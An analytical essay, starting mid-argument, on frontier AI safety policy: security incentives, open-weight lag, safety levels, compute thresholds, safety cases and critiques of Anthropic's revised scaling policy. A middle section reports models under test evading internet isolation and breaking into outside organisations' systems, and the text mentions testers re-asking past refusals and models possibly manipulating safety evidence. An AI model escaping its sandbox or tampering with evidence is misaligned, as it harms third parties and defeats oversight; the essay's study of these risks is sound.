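Developers also have too little incentive to pay for security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. (Nevo is also first author on the RAND report.) Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A $50 million measure that cuts the chance of a theft by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the world but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer will not buy it. A laboratory has a stronger motive to prevent leaks because its own staff are usually at risk first.

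### Open release and the four-month lag

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists benefits of these models. Users can keep their data on their own computers and adapt the model to their needs, and nobody can withdraw a model they rely on. Some safety research also requires the weights.

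A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses most of its safeguards. It can no longer monitor users, ban them, add a filter or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains, but users can often remove it. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anthropic conceded that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests if the company released its weights.

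Open models also limit what a careful developer can achieve alone. Even if one developer locks up a dangerous model, another may soon train one with similar abilities and publish the weights. By contrast, if one laboratory has the only sample of a virus and keeps it safe, other laboratories will not acquire the virus just because a few months have passed.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's Capabilities Index and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. In a similar study covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

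Suppose a closed model learns in January to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, and its developer contains it perfectly. If open models follow at the average lag of four months, anyone with enough computing power could get the same help in May, without filters. Containment would still have given everyone else four months to prepare. How much that helps depends on the danger. Companies can fix many software flaws in four months, but developing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

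The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance, given the uncertainty in the scores, that it is better than the closed one. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

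Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies with closed models do not always release their best systems, and Epoch could include only models with enough public results.

The average also combines many skills. On cyber tasks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only one nearly seven months older on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber in October 2026. None of these figures measures help with biological weapons. An open developer could lengthen the lag in that area by removing dangerous biology from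 its training data, or keep its own model from closing it by not publishing the weights.

Open models can be dangerous in practice even when their test scores lag. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Low prices also let attackers make more attempts. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

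Knowledge of how to build models can spread even if every developer protects its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. Limiting how much data leaves a building does not stop an employee from explaining an idea to someone outside it.

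### When a test releases the hazard

In 2026, models under test reached outside systems in several incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that they acted against real people in a small number of runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models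 Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the AISI incident is not thought to have caused any real-world harm.

The nearest biological counterpart is a laboratory-acquired infection, because in both cases studying the hazard releases it. Good testing can also make the hazard worse, as culturing a virus does. AI testers often switch off a model's safeguards because otherwise their results would partly reflect the safeguards. Drawing out a model's full capabilities therefore means running it in its most dangerous form.

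An infected technician carries the microbe out of the building, perhaps without knowing it. In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the company still controlled the model and could stop the test runs and quarantine the weights once staff understood what was happening. AI testers can also record what the model did, whereas investigators often cannot tell how a laboratory infection happened. But the record is useful only if somebody reads it in time, and Anthropic didn't find its three incidents until it reviewed old transcripts.

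Microbes escape through accidents and mistakes, but a capable model can look for a way out of its sandbox (an isolated computer system for running a model) if escaping would help with its task. The sandbox therefore has to withstand deliberate attack from the inside, which a laboratory wall does not. It may need to become stronger with each new model, even if the test stays the same.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing. It had originally allowed internet access to give the agents the same tools as a real attacker. Restricting that access makes an escape less likely, but it may lead testers to underestimate what the model could do for someone who doesn't restrict its access.

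## Can safety levels work without exact measurement?

Safety levels can work without exact measurement if the safeguards place little burden on developers. A developer only needs to know that its model might be dangerous to justify adding an inexpensive filter, but it needs much better evidence to justify stopping training. To stop, it also needs some assurance that its rivals will stop too, which it can't get by testing its own model.

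Developers and governments have tried four ways of acting on weak evidence:

| Approach | What someone has to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer: act well before the danger point | Roughly where the danger begins and how fast models are approaching it | Progress uses up the margin before the next test |
| Precautionary activation: act unless the evidence rules the danger out | Roughly how likely and how bad the harm is, and what the safeguard costs | It can demand very expensive measures on slight evidence |
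| Stand-in: act on something easy to count, such as training computation | How closely the stand-in tracks the danger | The relationship changes, so the rule catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones |
| Safety argument: judge a written case for each model | Enough about the model, its safeguards and its users to support the case | The judges may be the people who want to release the model |

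### Buffers

An engineer who isn't sure whether a bridge will hold 10 tonnes or 20 can post a limit of 5. An AI developer can leave a similar safety margin, but its models keep improving after testing, so the margin has to cover those improvements as well as measurement error.

A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(6/*T*) in six months. The table applies this formula to three doubling times for time horizons: METR's estimates of seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, and an intermediate value of four months.

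| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 18 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 10 months |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 7½ months |

On these figures, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy looks ample. It would last more than seven months even at the fastest pace, and the company planned to test at least every three months.

However, Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which grows much faster than time horizons do. In a note to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew roughly 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied three annual gains: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from more efficient training methods, and threefold (an informal estimate) from improvements after training. At that rate, effective compute grows about 5.9-fold in six months, so the sixfold buffer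 covered about six months of ordinary progress. Time horizons that doubled every seven months would grow only 1.8-fold in that time. The buffer could therefore correspond to less than a twofold increase in the length of task a model can handle.

Anthropic dropped the figure of six in the same October 2024 revision, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Testers instead had to match the effort an attacker would probably make and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. The company still left a margin for improvements made to a model after testing, but acknowledged that their size was very difficult to estimate.

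Anthropic was right that it couldn't justify a factor of six, but it couldn't justify any other factor either, and outsiders can check an informal estimate less easily than a number that may be wrong. A much larger buffer would not have solved the problem. At 35-fold growth a year, a 60-fold buffer would set off the alarm about 14 months before the danger point. Under the 2023 policy, a developer without the next level's safeguards would then have had to pause training while it worked out whether the alarm was false.

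### When precaution is worth its cost

A developer can also ask whether a safeguard is worth having, given how likely the danger is. In its simplest form, the rule is to act when:

probability of danger × harm × share of the harm that the safeguard prevents > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a dangerous AI system would cause $200 billion in harm, and a safeguard would prevent half of it. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting once the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ (200 × 0.5), or 1%. If it costs $50 billion, the probability has to exceed 50%.

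Now suppose months of testing show only that the probability is somewhere between 5% and 80%. That measurement is very imprecise, but it is enough to justify the cheap safeguard, which is worth adopting at either end of the range. The expensive one is worth adopting at the high end but not at the low end, so the developer can't tell from its tests whether to adopt it. This is why Anthropic could introduce its ASL-3 filters without determining whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and why the same evidence would have been a weak basis for a long pause.

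The two trigger points also depend heavily on the assumed harm, falling to 0.1% and 5% if the harm is 2,000 instead of 200. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, if one is thinking of an attack that kills thousands and the other of human extinction.

Anthropic's 2024 rule required it to upgrade its safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The rule did not consider how hard those safeguards would be to implement. This worked at ASL-3, where the safeguards were manageable. The next level could have required security against state hackers, which Anthropic did not know how to achieve without slowing down drastically. The company might then have had to stop because its tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, even if the model was not dangerous.

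OpenAI has also taken precautions before it had firm evidence. In a short Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025) reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI went further in August 2026, in response to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to systems that met the new standard, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

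Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that run began on 28 August.

This case is useful because OpenAI had options between a cheap filter and an indefinite halt. In the example above, a short pause might cost 4, which would make it worth taking at a probability of 4%, and it would give the developer time to collect better evidence. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to tell whether the preliminary evidence alone would have been enough.

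Precautionary safeguards can also be difficult to remove. A developer that adds a filter because it can't rule out a danger will usually still be unable to rule it out a year later, so the filter stays and keeps blocking some biologists' harmless questions. One filter may be only a small inconvenience, but a developer that adds a safeguard for every danger it can't rule out will eventually have many.

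### Counting computation

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a much simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

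These thresholds have direct consequences for companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the models that fall under the Californian and European definitions.

One advantage of computation as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested. The figure also doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts, and a model that recognises a test can't make it look smaller.

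The amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic estimated for the period up to 2024, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and three months. If improvements after training add another factor of three each year, the same tenfold drop will take only 13 months. Legislators would have to keep lowering a computation threshold for it to cover the same abilities, and it would then also cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous.

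Even at a single moment, the number of operations used in training does not measure what a model learned. Two developers could each use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, one to train a model on extensive virology data and the other to train a model on data with all dangerous biology removed. A specialised program for designing proteins could be more worrying than either and fall far below the threshold. The count also excludes the computation used to run the model, which can greatly extend its abilities.

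Computation is therefore a much better guide to which models need close examination than to which safeguards they need. The EU law uses it in roughly this way. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Arguing the case for each model

The most flexible approach is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Because safety cases are specific to a context, they are similar to WHO's move from fixed biosafety levels to an assessment of each activity.

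In a safety argument, strong evidence about one thing can make up for weak evidence about another. Suppose a company has to show that a determined novice has less than a 5% chance of getting serious help with a weapon. If its filters stop 97% of such people, the chance is at most 3% even if the model is certainly capable of helping, so the company doesn't need to measure that capability. If the filters stop only 90%, the company also has to show that the model is less than 50% likely to be capable of helping.

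This helps a lot when capabilities are hard to measure, but the argument then depends on how well the company has tested its safeguards. A company can also be wrong about its safeguards, as Anthropic was when the gap in its classifier went unnoticed for eleven months.

The available evidence for some dangers also changes over time. Anthropic's current policy includes the risk that a model with access to important systems carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says a developer's first argument that this risk is low may be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As models improve, the developer will probably need to rely on restrictions inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

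Even that evidence becomes doubtful at the threshold for automated research, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety argument and may be good at deception. Assessments of viruses have many sources of error too, but not this one, because the virus takes no part in the analysis. Under the policy, developers who reach this threshold should consider whether a model has manipulated key evidence.

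Anthropic's 2024 policy required a compelling case that no untested threat posed a substantial risk. To make this safety argument, staff can list the threats they considered and explain why they left others out, but they cannot address a threat that nobody has thought of.

### How Anthropic moved from levels to arguments

Anthropic has used all four approaches. Its 2023 policy combined a buffer, a test schedule tied to effective compute, and levels that covered both models and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its plans and finances so that a pause would be possible.

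The 2024 version separated capability thresholds from safeguards, so a model that crossed one threshold needed only the measures relevant to that danger. It also introduced the precautionary rule and two kinds of report, both partly inspired by safety cases in other industries. In a Capability Report, the company explained why a model was far enough below the thresholds, and in a Safeguards Report, it explained why the model's protections were good enough. In 2025 the company added more thresholds and dropped its promise to define each level in advance.

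Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic kept the ASL label for safeguards already in place. For future capabilities, it replaced lists of controls, which it now considered "overly rigid", with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved security against state hackers, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, into the industry recommendations.

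The main new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. They cover every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. Each report sets out the threats, the evidence about capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high, whereas a safety case is an argument that a system meets a standard.

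A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving the safeguards. Anthropic will grade its own progress in public, but the goals are not binding.

Anthropic's policy changed even more in how it accounts for rivals than in how it handles measurement. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an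 outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023, and he gave three main reasons for the change.

Karnofsky calls the zone of ambiguity the grey zone. The designers of the early policies had imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for the company to prevent serious harm, but with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks the grey zone may last a long time. If one company stopped during that period, he expects that most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

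The second reason was pressure on the people making the assessments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down alone, at enormous cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky says he felt strong pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure.

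Finally, Karnofsky thought the upper tiers were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from the best state hackers in that time without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years. Staff could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline came late. He contrasts this with the work on resisting jailbreaks for ASL-3, where the target was hard but achievable and many departments worked together to meet it.

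His remedy was to set ambitious goals that the company could meet, and to describe the risk honestly in a separate document that did not trigger a shutdown. He still thinks fixed lists of safeguards are useful where people understand the danger well enough to write them, which he thinks is at least partly true of ASL-3.

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The long, inconclusive effort to measure biological risk came after the activation, so it can't have been his original reason, though it probably strengthened his case.

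### The objections

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They worried most that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work at great expense would also show that it took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a Risk Report would attract as much attention, even if the company called the risk unacceptable in it. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

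They became more positive on a closer reading. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the 2024 footnote had already made the promise conditional. They think Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, which no other leading company did in a structured way.

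But they think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It could have set a minimum number of staff to work on its safety goals, for example, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much more critical. In his view, the levels were there to tie the company's hands, so that it would have to do something expensive or admit that it hadn't. A strong argument does neither, because Anthropic makes the argument and judges whether it is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model will be able to convince itself. thezvi adds that even people who trust Anthropic to judge its own case may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to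 judge theirs.

Thezvi also finds a gap in the commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. It makes no such promise for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which he considers the most likely situation.

Karnofsky replies that strict wording never provided much protection. A company that didn't care about safety would drop a burdensome promise as soon as it mattered, and a company that did care might be bound by a promise that no longer helped. He expects outsiders to compare the reports that companies publish and put pressure on the worst. Rewriting the policy took him about a year, which he offers as evidence that Anthropic cannot change it whenever it likes.

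This is a fair point about companies that don't care, but it applies less to companies whose staff are divided. They might keep an awkward promise because breaking it would be embarrassing. Karnofsky himself says the old policy worked at ASL-3 partly because it gave everyone in the company a public goal, and fear of embarrassment helped drive the work toward it.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to declare its AI research threshold met gives some support to his view that people will be more candid when candour has lighter consequences. Under the old policy, the consequences of such a declaration would have been much heavier. However, the company was about to sell shares, and the law penalises companies that mislead investors, so the new policy may not be the reason for the declaration. The declaration also didn't automatically stop anything, which thezvi had complained about.

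### Bad measurement or bad incentives?

Measurement failures explain only part of the policy's history. Suppose Anthropic had a perfect test, and it showed that a new model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The grey zone would disappear, and the company would have much better evidence to show governments. But it would still have no way to meet the security requirement quickly, and its rivals would still be free to carry on.

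Under the precautionary rule, whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on how many companies join it. In the earlier example, a measure that cost 50 and prevented half of a harm of 200 was worth taking at a probability of 50%. Suppose the measure is a pause, and a company that pauses alone prevents only 5% of the harm because others soon build similar models. The expected benefit is then at most 200 × 0.05, or 10, so the pause is not worth its cost even if the danger is certain. If all the leading companies pause together, they might prevent half the harm. The cost to each might also fall to 20, because none loses ground to a competitor, and the pause would then be worthwhile at a probability of 20%.

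In this example, a better test would have made no difference to the lone company, but an agreement with its rivals would have let it act on fairly weak evidence. The argument assumes that a company achieves little by pausing alone. If a pause alarmed governments into acting, as Williams and Freund think it might have, it would prevent a larger share of the harm. Karnofsky expects that, in the present political climate, competitors would instead use the pause to raise money and recruit staff. The rule is also based only on consequences, and some people will think it wrong to build something dangerous whatever anyone else does.

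The pressure on Anthropic's assessors came from incentives, but vague measurement made it worse. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees, it is hard to argue that the patient has no fever, but an assessor who wants to conclude that a model doesn't "significantly" help novices can usually find a defensible reason. Better tests would leave less room for this, and so would having someone else make the judgement.

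### What outside classification could add

Biologists have shared lists for classifying pathogens, so the person who wants to do an experiment does not decide its classification alone. The NIH Guidelines also require institutions that do certain genetic research to have a biosafety committee of at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. Members may not judge their own projects, but most of them can work for the institution, so the committee is only partly independent.

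AI developers mostly decide for themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter in some ways than those for biosafety committees. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and publish their own assessment, including whether they agree with the company's redactions. But Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval, and they cannot block a release. The policy requires a full review only when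 a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, although since April 2026 the trust has been able to request one at any time.

Karnofsky defends the late requirement on practical grounds. Few organisations have the expertise, many of the experts have friends at Anthropic, and the company would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer because it could not discuss confidential evidence in public. These are good reasons to begin with trials, and also reasons to fund independent reviewers. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could encourage this funding by promising to work with the reviewers.

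Outside assessors are likely to help more with incentives than with measurement. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's confidential evidence and still could not establish whether the company had crossed its AI research threshold. But they could criticise the February report in public, which would have been harder for an assessor inside the company.

A shared list of graded models could also help with measurement. If one body tested every company's models with the same tools, token limits and baseline, its past decisions would show what words such as "significantly" meant in practice. A tester could then compare a new model with several already graded, much as a virologist compares a new virus with its relatives. The list would need constant revision, since new tools can make an old model more capable, and the body would need access to unreleased models.

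The EU has taken a step towards common rules in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the dangers it singles out, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier above the model's present level. They must also allow a safety margin for errors in their assessments and weaknesses in their safeguards. European rules therefore still use levels, although Anthropic has stopped defining future ones in its own policy. But requiring measurable tiers does not give developers a way to measure them, and because each developer draws up its own tiers, two companies can put the same ability in different ones.

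Both Anthropic and OpenAI now want governments to do more. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, using similar standards of evidence across countries. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Such rules would make it harder for one company to gain by ignoring a danger, but a regulator would still have to decide when a model had reached a given capability. thezvi, who wants someone other than the companies to judge their arguments, acknowledges that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes.

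Karnofsky compares his preferred system to medicines regulation, in which a company makes its case and an agency decides. A medicines regulator can require a trial in patients, and the drug will be the same when the trial ends. If an AI regulator required a laboratory trial with 860 novices, the company would probably be seeking permission to release a more capable model by the time the results were ready.
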